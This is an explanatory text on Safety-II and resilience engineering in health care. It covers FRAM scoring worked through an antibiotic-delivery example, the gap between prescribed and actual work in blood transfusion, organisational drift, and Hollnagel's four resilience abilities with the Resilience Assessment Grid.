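On the bad afternoon, the doctor saw one more patient before entering the order. This delayed the order by ten minutes, and the bag missed the 17:30 round. The next round brought it to the ward during the nurses' handover, and no second nurse was free until 18:30. Meanwhile, the patient's own nurse had used the idle line to start another drug the patient needed, which ran until 18:50. The ten-minute delay had become an hour, and the dose was fifty minutes late. But the doctor's delay was ordinary, the pharmacy took its usual twenty minutes, the porter kept to the timetable, and the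 nurses did the check the hospital wanted.

The dose can also be wrong without a failed step. Suppose that doctors on this ward enter the standard dose and rely on the pharmacist to reduce it if a blood test shows weak kidneys, but some doctors check the result and adjust the dose themselves. One afternoon the laboratory is slow. The pharmacist sees no result and assumes that the doctor has dealt with it, which is often true. The nurses compare the bag with the order, which would catch a pharmacy mistake, but the excessive dose came from the order, so the two match.

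Analysts use FRAM to find variations worth damping and adjustments worth making easier. To make another late dose less likely, a porter could carry first doses of antibiotics immediately, or the ward could keep a small stock. If nurses sometimes telephone the pharmacy about a missing bag, the hospital could give them a direct number. It could also make the pharmacist's help with doses more dependable by showing on each order whether the kidney result has arrived. Patriarca and colleagues also suggest using the map to choose what to monitor. Here, a useful indicator would be the number of urgent bags that just miss a porter's round.

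A conventional investigator might have asked the doctor to enter orders sooner. This would have prevented the bad afternoon, but so would ten extra minutes in the pharmacy.

### Putting numbers on the map

The map shows which variations could combine, but not which combinations to examine first. In slides for a meeting of FRAM users, Patriarca (2017) said he was aiming for a reliable and reproducible method for risk assessment and accident analysis. The version he published with Di Gravio and Costantino gives every output two scores.

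| Score | Timing | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | Precise |
| 2 | Too early | Acceptable |
| 3 | Too late | Imprecise |
| 4 | Not at all | Wrong |

The analyst multiplies the two scores, so a higher product means a more variable output. At each coupling, meaning each link from one function's output to another function, there are two more factors, one for timing and one for precision. The factor is 2 if the coupling amplifies the variation, 1 if it has no effect and 0.5 if it damps the variation. A final factor represents the conditions of the day:

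coupling score = timing × precision × timing factor × precision factor × scenario factor

To obtain the scenario factor, the analyst rates how much each relevant condition is disturbing work (1, 2 or 4) and how sensitive the function is to that condition (0, 0.5 or 1). The analyst multiplies the two ratings for each condition, adds the products and divides by the number of conditions. The factor is the result or 1, whichever is larger.

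For the antibiotic, suppose the relevant conditions are staff workload and the state of the computer system, and that every function has a sensitivity of 1 to workload and 0.5 to the computers. On an ordinary afternoon, workload rates 2 and the computers, which are working normally, rate 1, so the scenario factor is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. Around handover, workload rises to 4 and the factor to (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 2 = 2.25.

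On the bad afternoon, the doctor's order came too late for the porter's round (3) and its dose was acceptable (2), so the product is 6. The missed round amplified the delay, so the timing factor is 2, and the precision factor is 1. The coupling between ordering and dispensing therefore scores 6 × 2 × 1.25 = 15 under ordinary conditions and 6 × 2 × 2.25 = 27 in the busy period.

Patriarca and colleagues set the critical level at 24 and looked for scores above it. They obtained this level from a case they judged worrying, in which the output is too late (3) and only acceptable (2), the coupling is amplifying (2), and the scenario is of medium difficulty (2).

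The researchers had experts give each function a probability distribution rather than a single score, which would imply that the doctor behaves the same way every time. A function that is typically on time has a 70 percent chance of scoring 1 for timing, 15 percent of scoring 2, 10 percent of scoring 3 and 5 percent of scoring 4. For precision, the chances of scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent for a typically precise output, and 5, 70, 20 and 5 percent for a typically acceptable one.

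The next stage is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly draws a timing score and a precision score, calculates the coupling score, and repeats this 1,000 times. The coupling is critical if more than 5 percent of the results exceed 24. This example has only sixteen combinations of timing and precision, so the percentages can be calculated exactly. The calculation below assumes that orders are typically on time and acceptable, that the other outputs are typically on time and precise, and that every coupling amplifies delay.

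| Coupling | Share of scores over 24, ordinary afternoon | Share of scores over 24, busy period |
|---|---|---|
| Order to dispense | 1.75% | 18% |
| Dispense to check | 1% | 6% |
| Check to give | 1% | 6% |

In the busy period, a product of 6 for the timing and precision scores is enough to pass the critical level, compared with 12 on an ordinary afternoon. All three couplings become critical. Patriarca and colleagues would call the whole sequence a critical path because it has at least three functions joined by at least two critical couplings. The first coupling has by far the highest share, so the analyst would start there.

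Their own application concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway's protected area. Three experts supplied the scores for a map of 24 functions, and the researchers compared six scenarios. The radio equipment linking pilots and controllers almost never exceeded the critical level in the three scenarios without outside disruption. With a disruption such as a blackout, the share rose to 15.8 percent. Communication between pilots and controllers was central to the critical path even in the mildest scenario.

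The results look more exact than they are. "Too late" scores 3 and "on time" scores 1, but nobody has found that a late output is three times as bad. Multiplying the scores also lets precision make up for lateness. If the pharmacist reliably corrects the dose, the precision factor falls to 0.5. In the busy period the late order then scores 13.5 instead of 27, and the share over 24 falls from 18 percent to 1.75 percent. The coupling no longer counts as critical, although the correct dose arrives just as late.

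The simulation also leaves out much of what the example was meant to illustrate. On the bad afternoon the bag was late because the order was late, but the formula gives the pharmacy a 70 percent chance of being on time whatever the doctor did. The analyst finds the path by noticing that critical couplings are next to each other on the map, and no calculation passes a delay along it. The results also vary by chance, so with 1,000 draws a coupling whose true share is 6 percent would come out at or below 5 percent about one time in ten.

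The 2017 paper notes that analysing real data may help validate the method. The method's probabilities are expert estimates, and a hospital could not use them unchanged, since they give even a typically precise function a 5 percent chance of being wrong. *FRAM to assess performance variability in everyday work*, a railway application by the same group (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2017), also drew partly on expert judgement. The scores are probably best used to rank couplings within one map, with the analyst checking whether each high or low rank makes sense.

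### From description to control

Verhagen and colleagues think FRAM is good for examining everyday work with the people who do it, and for persuading managers that a simple fix is unlikely to be enough. They find much less guidance on what to do next. The FRAM book recommends that organisations "dampen" variability that is getting out of control, which reminds Verhagen and colleagues of the Safety-I thinking that Hollnagel criticises. They do not see how an organisation could do this except by returning to established methods of restricting what people do. They also report that researchers using FRAM often struggle to show that the work improved.

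The runway paper supports them. Patriarca and colleagues do derive recommendations from a map, but most of these concern compliance. They recommend that air traffic managers look for departures from standard phraseology, check that controllers and pilots use full call signs, and verify that all communications about a runway take place on the same frequency. A safety department could have made the same list without knowing about Safety-II. The map gave a reason to start with these rules rather than the many others that apply at an airport.

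Verhagen and colleagues would prefer organisations to use what they learn about everyday work to strengthen informal learning or cooperation between professions, with less emphasis on barriers and controls. In the antibiotic example, this might mean that pharmacists and doctors agree on who checks the kidney result. That is a good idea, but it leaves both with less freedom than before. It is hard to find an improvement to this ward that does not restrict somebody.

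### Whether variation matters inside safe limits

Leveson raises a more basic objection in her paper on health care, where she argues that variation is a safety concern only when behaviour moves outside safe boundaries. In her account, engineers do not generally try to stop people from varying what they do, and they keep people in systems because people can adapt. Their job is to design the system so that ordinary variation is harmless and the system stays safe even when someone goes beyond the boundaries.

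On the antibiotic ward, this would mean first defining the dangerous states, such as a dose that starts too late or exceeds what the patient's kidneys can clear. Keeping a stock of antibiotics on the ward would be a better remedy than monitoring how promptly doctors enter orders, because the doctor's ten minutes would no longer matter. A designer who began with the hazard would probably find this remedy sooner than one who began by mapping every variation.

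Leveson also explains why safety cannot depend on adjustment alone. People can respond to a danger only if they know about it in time and have the means to act on it. The operators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement that they needed to control the reactors, and their instruments lost power. Hospitals install backup generators for the same reason, instead of counting on staff to adapt to a power cut.

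Safe boundaries are hard to locate. On the bad afternoon, every step was within its customary limits, and only the combination was unsafe. To set a safe limit for the doctor's delay, someone has to know about the porter's timetable, the handover and the shared line, and FRAM is a way of finding out. Leveson herself cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the boundaries of safe behaviour and usually discover them only by crossing them. If that is right, variation inside the boundaries is also worth monitoring, at least where nobody has worked out how the limits of different steps combine.

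Hollnagel and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the value of variation, that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". They reason that all outcomes, good and bad, depend on performance variability, so a manager who eliminates it to prevent failures will also lose successes. This is a sound argument against eliminating all variation, but it does not show that removing one particular variation will do more harm than good.

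Leveson's counterexamples are ordinary safety rules. Pilots lock the cockpit door, builders may not use highly flammable materials for houses, and electricians may not wire them in whatever way seems convenient. Pilots in an emergency have no time to reason from first principles, so they train on fixed procedures and depart from them if they don't work. She accepts that constraints have drawbacks. A Germanwings co-pilot used the locked cockpit door to keep his captain out and crashed the aircraft into a mountain, but she judges this danger much less likely than the intrusions that locked doors prevent.

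Hollnagel and colleagues qualify their claim, writing that people need to make only small adjustments in "tractable and well-engineered systems", among which they list aviation, mining and manufacturing. Verhagen and colleagues likewise expect standardisation and checklists to work for the repeatable parts of health care, such as specialised clinics that treat many similar patients. They consider extra barriers riskier when patients have several illnesses or the team is large, because each barrier adds complexity. The boundary between the two kinds of work is not obvious. Hollnagel and colleagues count aviation as tractable, while Patriarca and colleagues chose air traffic management because they consider it intractable.

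The antibiotic example allows a more direct test, since both of the following rules constrain normal work. If the computer rejects an order until the kidney result is in, the ordered doses become precise, but the orders typically come too late. With the distributions from the 2017 paper, the share of scores over 24 for the coupling between ordering and dispensing rises from 18 to 24.5 percent in the busy period. If instead a porter must leave at once with any first dose of an antibiotic, a late order no longer means a missed round. The timing factor falls from 2 to 1, and the share drops from 18 to 1.75 percent.

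The scores are too crude for the exact percentages to mean much, but the directions are plausible. The computer rule blocks an adjustment that doctors were making for a good reason, to start treatment before all the results were in. Its effect is what Hollnagel and colleagues predict. The porter rule removes a variation that helped no one on the ward, though porters would make extra trips and other deliveries might wait.

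Constraints can therefore make normal work safer, provided somebody has found out what the variation was for and what else depends on it. The written procedure for antibiotics is unlikely to contain this information. It would probably list the order, the bag, the check and the infusion, but not the porters' timetable or what the pharmacist assumes about the doctor.

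## Work as imagined and work as done

Safety-II writers have two terms for the difference between the antibiotic procedure and what happens on the ward. Work-as-imagined is how designers and managers think people do the work, including what they write into procedures. Work-as-done is how people actually do it. Much of the practical advice in Safety-II is about finding where the two differ and deciding what to do about it. Deciding is harder, because a departure from the procedure may keep patients safe or lead to an accident.

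### Where the distinction comes from

French ergonomists drew this distinction long before Hollnagel wrote about Safety-II. Two teams in France began to analyse work around the time of the Second World War, according to a 2005 history by François Daniellou that is excerpted on OnWork's *Theme* page on ergonomics. At the national railway company, a researcher named Pacaud began observing people at work because of her studies on how to rate and validate tests. French-speaking ergonomists came to call the official version of work *le travail prescrit* (prescribed work) and the actual one *le travail réalisé* (work carried out).

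Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023), in *The importance of understanding work-as-done*, trace the modern terms "work as imagined" and "work as done" to two publications of 1983. The French psychologists Leplat and Hoc distinguished the task, meaning the goal an organisation sets and the conditions for reaching it, from the activity, meaning what a person does to reach it. The same year, Hollnagel and Woods proposed cognitive systems engineering, which treats people and their machines as a single system. They were concerned that designers may build a machine around a wrong idea of how its operator thinks.

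In lecture slides, Hollnagel (2017) adds that planners who organise work and safety staff who investigate and audit it, like designers, have ideas about how work is done. A nurse may therefore be working with a computer system, a staffing plan and an audit form based on three different ideas of the job.

Shorrock divides work further, into four varieties that overlap but never match completely (reproduced in Hodges' Model, *Fallacies of Work as Imagined*, 2019). The invented examples below concern a nurse who takes blood samples.

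| Variety | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work-as-imagined | What people suppose happens when others do the work | A manager pictures the nurse at the bedside with everything she needs to hand. |
| Work-as-prescribed | What rules, procedures and training lay down | The nurse must check the patient's identity, take the blood and label the tube before she leaves the bed. |
| Work-as-disclosed | What people say or write about the work | The nurse tells an auditor that she labels tubes at the bedside. |
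| Work-as-done | What people actually do | On busy mornings she takes three samples and labels them at the desk, where the printer is. |

Work-as-disclosed is a useful addition because researchers and managers learn about most work by asking about it. According to a summary of Shorrock (2020) in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, accounts of work differ from the work itself because some speakers know little about it, technical details are hard to convey, and people fear the consequences of being frank.

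Training can change what people disclose about incidents. In 2016, Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT), the UK scheme that collects transfusion incidents, began asking reporters to score from 0 to 10 how far staff, the local environment, the organisation and government had each contributed. A year later it added a short self-teaching package. *Human Factors in Blood Transfusion* (Watt, 2019) reports that people who had used the package gave staff slightly lower scores and the other three factors higher ones. The incidents themselves are unlikely to have changed in the same way.

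### Why the two differ

Hollnagel's account of intractable systems implies that a procedure always leaves something out. Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model*, explain the same problem in terms of supply and demand. A hospital hires staff, buys equipment and writes protocols for the demand it expects from past experience. The patients who arrive on a given day never match the forecast exactly, and staff compensate for the difference.

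Procedures also accumulate. Hollnagel's 2017 slides cite a count by Carthey and colleagues, who found that about 75 clinical guidelines and policies apply to emergency surgery on a broken hip. Each may be sensible, but a surgical team has to follow them all for one patient in one night. Investigations of errors can add more. When a nurse takes blood from one patient and labels it with another's details, transfusion staff call the error "wrong blood in tube". It happens in roughly one sample in 2,000, and Hollnagel (2017), in *Health Care*, reports an Australian response to it that contained 40 recommendations: twelve on equipment, nine on staff, eight on culture, six on procedures, three on the environment and two on the patient.

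Managers have trouble noticing any of this because they work at a distance from the ward. In a passage quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Reflection on the varieties of human work*, Shorrock calls our picture of other people's work "a gross simplification" and says its errors depend partly on how much their jobs differ from ours. The information that reaches managers also doesn't show the gap. For example, a correctly labelled sample arriving at the laboratory gives no indication of where the nurse was standing when she attached the label.

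Anderson and colleagues expect some difference between work-as-imagined and work-as-done to remain however good the protocol is. They point out that people also adapt when nothing forces them to, because they like to control their own work and look for ways to make it quicker and less tiring. Other writers hold that organisations can and should bring work-as-imagined and work-as-done together.

### What transfusion staff described

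Blood transfusion is a good place to study the gap because the official process is clear and the results are mostly excellent. Hollnagel's slides list nine steps:

1. A clinician requests blood.
2. Someone takes a sample from the patient.
3. The laboratory receives the sample.
4. Laboratory staff test it.
5. They select a suitable component, such as red cells.
6. They label the component for the patient.
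7. Someone collects it from the laboratory.
8. A clinician prescribes the transfusion.
9. Ward staff check the component at the bedside and give it.

According to Watt's slides, the UK transfuses about 2.3 million blood components a year and had 14 preventable deaths in 2018, or about one for every 167,000 components. Most efforts to improve on this record involve checking whether staff follow the standard procedures.

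For *Resilience in the blood transfusion process*, Watt, Jun and Waterson (2019) went through the whole process with the people who carry it out. According to Watt's slides, the researchers asked staff at each step about the biggest or most recent difficulty they had met in that procedure and what they had done about it. The researchers never asked whether anyone broke the rules. Watt calls the result "audit magic" because people explain the problem and volunteer their workaround in the same answer.

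In the published study, 37 employees described 66 adaptations, most of them prompted by problems with staffing or poor computer systems. Staff usually responded by changing a task or process, because that was what they could change, and Watt and colleagues note that the underlying problem often remained. The slides report 99 adaptations from 59 staff in four hospitals. Everyone the researchers asked gave at least one example, and each of the nine steps had between 3 and 19 adaptations.

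These numbers show that adaptation occurs throughout a process with a very good safety record, but they don't measure how often staff depart from procedure. Staff answered a question about a memorable difficulty, which presupposes that they had one, so an adaptation made once counts the same as one made every morning. The answers are also work-as-disclosed, though the friendly wording probably made people franker than an audit would.

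In *Understanding Resilience and Adaptation in the Blood Transfusion Process*, Watt, Jun and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier pilot in three English hospitals that sorted adaptations by the reason for them. People make a preferred adaptation when the system is adequate but they have found a better way to work, and a forced adaptation when the system is inadequate and they cannot otherwise finish the job. Watt's everyday example of a forced adaptation is fastening a shirt with a safety pin when there is no time to sew on a button. In the published study, 83 percent of the adaptations were forced and 17 percent were improvements of the preferred kind, which are called proactive there.

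Managers or colleagues were largely unaware of 79 percent of the adaptations. For the larger sample, Watt's slides show that the researchers asked how supportive the manager or department had been, and the answer was "not applicable" for 73 of the 99 adaptations. Watt reads this as a sign that staff often adapt without approval. Some respondents may have meant only that the matter was too small to mention, so the figure is probably better evidence that staff didn't report adaptations than that they hid them.

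Observers have found similar variation. *Blood sampling*, a study that used FRAM, drew on 50 observations, 15 interviews and a year of incident data from all Scottish hospitals. The order of the steps in taking a sample and the number of people involved varied with the equipment, the workload and the staff available. The 61 incident reports contained too little about such conditions to explain the errors. About a third of 76 older SHOT reports also lacked the information Watt needed.

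### Recording the gap

Anderson and colleagues designed their model, Concepts for Applying Resilience Engineering (CARE), so that researchers could record these differences systematically. In the model, work-as-imagined is an intended alignment between demand and capacity. Demand includes the number of patients, how ill they are and the standards the hospital must meet. Capacity includes staff, skills, equipment and procedures. When demand and capacity do not match, the researcher records the misalignment, how staff adapted to it, and the outcome for patients, staff and the hospital.

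Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding complex work using an extension of the resilience CARE model*, tried this on five wards of a London teaching hospital. Two observers followed staff for 88.5 hours, and the researchers then went through the field notes and marked each misalignment and adaptation. They found 365 misalignments, about four an hour, and could link 212 of them to an adaptation. They sorted the misalignments into six types: equipment, staffing, communication, space, process and workflow. The field notes contain pairs like these:

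| Misalignment | What staff did | Type of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| A patient who needs oxygen must leave the ward, which has no cylinders. | A nurse suggests that the porter fetch one from another ward. | Moving equipment |
| Another medical team is short of help. | A junior doctor leaves her own ward round to join it. | Moving staff |
| The usual meeting room has been closed for three weeks. | The team meets in the corridor. | Changing how a process is done |
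| A phone call takes a doctor away from the bedside. | A nurse practitioner takes over the notes. | Changing who does it |
| The switchboard sends all outside calls to one ward. | The ward manager looks up other wards' patients for callers. | Working outside one's role |

Staff most often adapted by changing how they did a task, but when they were short of people, they mostly took on work outside their role. Teams usually tried the formal remedy first, such as asking for another nurse or a piece of equipment, and improvised when the request failed.

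The model is good at drawing attention to conditions a procedure leaves out, but it does not show how well staff dealt with them. For example, the team avoided the doctors' office because people in the main corridor could overhear through its open windows, but then met in a corridor, where the researchers noted a lack of privacy. The table lists this only as an adaptation of process. It is also unclear what happened with the 153 misalignments that have no linked adaptation, since staff may have adapted without being observed or patients may have waited.

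Anderson and Watt later reviewed root-cause analyses of Never Events at a large London hospital trust to see whether Safety-II ideas could improve them. Never Events are certain serious incidents, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body or transfusion of incompatible blood, that the National Health Service considers wholly preventable when hospitals follow national guidance. The definition therefore implies that doing the prescribed work properly would have prevented the incident. The analyses identified many weaknesses in the system that their proposed actions did not address. Anderson and Watt rated the analyses low to moderate for effectiveness and low for resilience, and concluded that investigators should also examine work-as-done and the misalignments between demand and capacity.

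The investigators had recorded many of the system's weaknesses but then recommended something else. This is a flaw in the reports, though the study covers only one trust, and its authors were judging other people's work by a standard they had helped to create. Some of the neglected weaknesses may have had no bearing on the incident. The study also cannot show that acting on them would have prevented another incident.

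### What to do about a gap

A manager who discovers that staff label blood tubes at the desk has several options. The obvious one is to enforce labelling at the bedside, and sometimes that is correct. Bedside labelling is worth insisting on because later steps are unlikely to reveal a mislabelled tube unless the laboratory has an earlier result to compare. Suppose a nurse puts one patient's details on another patient's blood. The laboratory then records the wrong blood group and issues blood to match. A second nurse makes the final check at the bedside and finds nothing wrong, because the name on the bag matches the name on the patient's wristband.

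The final check is also worth enforcing. Watt, Jun and Waterson (2016), in *Noticing errors in blood transfusion*, searched 2,410 near-miss reports and found 778 in which somebody had prevented harm by noticing an error. Clinical staff noticed 552 of these errors, 327 at the bedside check. We cannot tell from the reports how many errors the check missed, but a ward that skipped it would clearly lose a lot of protection.

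Enforcing a procedure works only if people can follow it. If the label printer is at the desk and a nurse has to draw blood from nine patients before the morning round, a stern reminder may change what she tells the auditor but not what she does. The gap between prescribed and actual work then becomes harder to find.

Rewriting the procedure suits cases in which staff have found a way of working that is at least as safe as the official one and that others could use. Watt and her co-authors recommend this for preferred adaptations. It already happens informally. Anderson and colleagues observe that many local policies, such as those for escalating a problem to senior staff, contain elements that began as improvisations. They add that a rewritten procedure becomes part of work-as-imagined and staff will adapt it in turn. Rewriting may also add to the number of guidelines, of which a hip operation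 already has 75, so a manager who adds one should look for another to withdraw.

When an adaptation is forced, it is usually better to remove the condition that forces it. Watt and her co-authors think that few of these workarounds are worth sharing, and that the surrounding system probably needs to change. Here that would mean a portable printer, or enough staff for the morning round. Nurses cannot arrange either on their own authority, so they moved the labelling instead. Removing the condition is also the slowest and most expensive option, so a hospital that chooses it may need to enforce the old rule in the meantime and help nurses comply.

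Some gaps between procedure and practice need no response. If a nurse borrows a blood-glucose meter from the next ward once a month, the system is working well enough, but if she borrows it every day, her ward needs its own. Anderson and colleagues left open whether care improves more when hospitals bring practice and procedure closer together or when they make staff better able to adapt. The answer probably differs between steps, even within a process as short as transfusion.

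### Telling a useful adaptation from drift

All these choices depend on knowing whether an adaptation is safe, and staff who have made it many times without harm will think it is. Drift is the slow movement of normal practice towards danger through steps that each look acceptable. Two studies of American disasters explain how it happens.

In April 1994, two US fighter aircraft shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, an organisational researcher and army officer, investigated the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The operation's rules required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered it. Over about three years, the helicopter crews had got into the habit of entering before the sweep, and they stayed on a radio frequency meant for aircraft outside the zone. This suited the crews and had caused no harm. But the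 fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Snook calls this practical drift, in which each group's local practice gradually departs from the written rules while the group assumes that everyone else still follows them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, judged that the rings still had a margin of safety, and approved further launches. They did the same as the damage grew worse, and each decision became the baseline for the next. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She found that the engineers had documented the damage and presented it in formal reviews,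 as the rules required, and had concealed nothing.

Snook's case suggests that organisations should bring adaptations into the open, as Safety-II writers recommend. It also makes the transfusion finding, that colleagues did not know about most adaptations, look more worrying. Vaughan's case shows that openness is not enough. Everyone responsible for the O-rings could read about the damage, and they accepted it because 24 flights had succeeded. By the calculation used earlier for clean records, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent. The coldest of those launches was at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), and on the morning of the accident the air was only just above freezing.

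Anderson and colleagues say that no adaptation is right or wrong in itself, and that one that works today may do harm in a slightly different context. They also describe how successful adaptation could drive drift. If staff cope for long enough, managers may conclude that they need fewer staff, which leads to a heavier workload and more adaptation. Shorrock's *The archetypes of human work* (2017) describes how insiders can come to see workarounds as acceptable and unremarkable.

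Shorrock's observation exposes a weakness in Watt's method. Staff who are asked about difficulties will mention workarounds that still feel like workarounds, but they are least likely to mention the oldest ones, which nobody thinks of as difficulties any more. Snook and Vaughan would worry most about these. Hollnagel's point that whatever goes wrong today has usually gone right many times before also applies to the helicopters.

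Dividing adaptations into preferred and forced ones doesn't show which are dangerous either, because the division concerns why people adapted. A nurse who labels tubes at the desk because it is more comfortable and one who does it because she has no printer create the same danger. Neither nurse can learn much about that danger from her own record. At the general rate of one mix-up in 2,000 samples, a nurse who takes 500 samples a year would cause one about every four years. If labelling at the desk doubled her risk, she would cause one about every two years, and she might not hear about it.

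A good objection to relying on the concept of drift is that investigators can find it after any accident, so a useful test for drift has to work before anyone is hurt. Chuang and Wears write that everyday clinical work contains innumerable small anomalies, which people implicate in adverse events "rightly or wrongly". Someone who examined an uneventful day over Iraq would have found the helicopters breaking the same rule.

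Such a test has to start from the hazard, as Leveson recommends, and its other questions can come from the two disasters. For any adaptation, staff and managers can ask which danger the original step controlled and whether something else now controls it. They can ask who relies on the step and whether those people know it has changed. They can also compare the practice with the original standard, since the O-rings would have passed every comparison with the previous month's practice. Borrowing a meter passes the test if the neighbouring ward knows where it is. Labelling at the desk fails because nothing else prevents the mix-up and the laboratory relies on the label.

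Studying ordinary work would reveal the desk labelling, but stopping it takes a test like this, which works only if somebody knows what each step is for. With 75 guidelines for one operation, many staff will not know this. Procedure writers could help by putting the reason beside the rule. A nurse who has read that no later check is likely to catch a mislabelled tube has a better reason to walk back to the bed.

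## The four abilities: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning

Hollnagel lists four abilities that an organisation needs for resilient performance: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. He also calls them potentials, because an organisation may have them and not use them when they are needed. Nurses and managers use two of them, monitoring and learning, when they notice that staff label blood tubes at the desk and change the practice before a patient gets the wrong blood.

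### What each ability requires

Hollnagel defines the four abilities in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010), and Verhagen and colleagues illustrate them with a simplified account of a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic.

To respond, people have to detect that something has happened, judge it important enough to act on, know what to do and when, and have the resources to do it. In the pandemic example, the hospital changed staff schedules and moved non-urgent services into the community to make room for COVID-19 patients. An organisation can lack this ability even when everyone sees the problem. On the bad afternoon in the antibiotic example, the nurses knew the patient needed the drug but had nobody free to do the second check.

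Monitoring means watching both the organisation's own performance and its surroundings for changes that could soon affect the work. The hospital tracked COVID-19 admissions and staff sickness. Hollnagel insists on leading indicators, which change before the event of interest, because lagging indicators reveal a problem only afterwards. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the question, since admissions rise after infections but some days before the demand for intensive care beds. Seeing this requires an understanding of how the hospital works, and Hollnagel warns that people without it tend to choose indicators by spurious correlation. Afonso-Fernandes, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing resilience potentials in management of occupational safety and health in hospitals* that every event comes as a surprise when monitoring is missing.

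Anticipating means considering developments beyond current operations, such as new technology, new laws or changes in what customers need. The hospital made long-term predictions of how an expected rise in infections would affect its capacity. Hollnagel says that anticipating goes further than conventional risk assessment, because an organisation also has to consider opportunities and changes in its resources. He thinks very few organisations put serious effort into it. A hospital that neglects it may cope well with this month's patients but have too few intensive care nurses in December because it did not start training them in September.

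For Hollnagel, learning means that people change what they do because of experience. An organisation that fills a database with accident reports has learned nothing if its staff carry on as before. In the pandemic example, the hospital looked back at earlier waves, asked what had worked and why, and questioned its beliefs about good care in such conditions. Experience can also mislead; Leveson notes, for example, that procedures effective against most viruses were less effective against COVID-19. According to Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues, an organisation that did not learn would always prepare its responses for the same events.

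### How the abilities depend on one another

An invented hospital shows how each ability affects the others. Suppose it has enough nurses for 20 intensive care beds, the number of patients is rising by two a day, and managers need five days to bring in nurses from other wards. To have the extra nurses in place before the unit is full, managers must start at this number of patients:

starting point = staffed beds − (days needed × daily rise) = 20 − (5 × 2) = 10

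If staff wait until there are 16 patients, the unit is full after two days and has 26 patients by the fifth day. They need the daily count to know when to start, so they cannot respond in time without monitoring.

After the first wave, staff find that the hospital had enough nurses for only 16 beds because so many were ill. The starting point falls to 16 − 10 = 6 patients, and managers now have to count sick nurses as well as patients, so learning has changed both when they act and what they monitor.

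Starting at six patients would disrupt the other wards whenever intensive care became slightly busier than usual. But if managers expect another wave in winter, they can train ward nurses over the summer, so that moving them takes two days instead of five. The starting point then rises to 16 − (2 × 2) = 12, so anticipating the wave lets managers respond to a later warning. This calculation assumes a steady rise, but in an epidemic the daily rise often grows. Managers who rely on last week's figure will then start too late, so they also need a forecast to set the starting point.

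This interdependence is a good reason to consider the abilities together, but it does not show that there are exactly four. *Resilient Health Care*, a systematic review, notes that the four are not presented as a theory, and that Hollnagel and others suggested using them as a generic model. Provan and colleagues' slightly different list keeps anticipation, readiness to respond and learning, has no separate heading for monitoring, and adds synchronization, which means coordinating information and action between departments. Poor synchronization delayed the dose on the antibiotic ward.

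### The Resilience Assessment Grid

Hollnagel argues that resilience is something an organisation does, not something it has, and that no single measurement can represent it. The Resilience Assessment Grid therefore has separate questions for each ability. According to *Measurement of resilience potential* (Chuang, Ou and colleagues, 2020), the general version has 64 questions on 39 topics.

An analyst begins by adapting the questions to the organisation. Hollnagel's short version includes questions about how long the organisation can sustain a response, how its indicators were validated, how many years ahead it looks, and whether it learns from successes as well as failures. In *RAG*, a chapter of *Safety-II in Practice*, he warns against using these questions without adapting them. Chuang and colleagues adapted them to emergency departments by comparing them with the policies and procedures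 of three hospitals. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation and nuclear safety agency, has a one-page version, and its *Holistic Safety MicroTools* includes a question about how staff make sure that operations are not drifting.

People who know the work then answer the questions, and they or the analyst rate the answers. Hollnagel's short version has six ratings: excellent, satisfactory, acceptable, unacceptable, deficient and missing. He tells raters to judge how the organisation typically works rather than how badly its last accident turned out. The analyst combines the ratings for each ability, plots the results on a chart with one axis per ability, and joins the four points to make a profile.

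The ratings below are invented. They describe the antibiotic ward on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), before and after the hospital installed a screen that lists every first dose and the minutes since the doctor ordered it.

| Ability | Question | January | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding | Can we get a bag quickly if it misses the porter's round? | 2 | 3 |
| Responding | Can we find a second nurse to check it? | 2 | 2 |
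| Monitoring | Do we know which first doses are running late? | 1 | 5 |
| Monitoring | Do we check that our warnings are correct? | 2 | 4 |
| Anticipating | Do we plan for changes to staffing and the porters' timetable? | 2 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Do we prepare for the winter months? | 3 | 3 |
| Learning | Do we discuss doses that arrived on time as well as late ones? | 2 | 2 |
| Learning | Do we change anything as a result? | 2 | 3 |

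From January to July, the average for monitoring rises from 1.5 to 4.5, while anticipating stays at 2.5. Responding and learning each rise from 2 to 2.5, but these changes are too small to mean much because each comes from one question moving by one point. The average of the four abilities rises from 2 to 3, mostly because of monitoring, so a manager who looked only at that figure would wrongly think the whole ward had improved. The nurses can now see that a dose is late, but they still have nobody to check it during the handover. The profile suggests that the ward should work on responding next, perhaps by letting a pharmacist make the second check.

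The drawing exaggerates the change further, because the area of the profile more than doubles while the average rating rises by only half. The area of a four-sided profile is half the product of two sums, each of which adds the ratings on two opposite axes. With responding opposite anticipating, and monitoring opposite learning, the area grows from ½ × 4.5 × 3.5 = 7.9 to ½ × 5 × 7 = 17.5. Readers should look at the distance along each axis and ignore the area.

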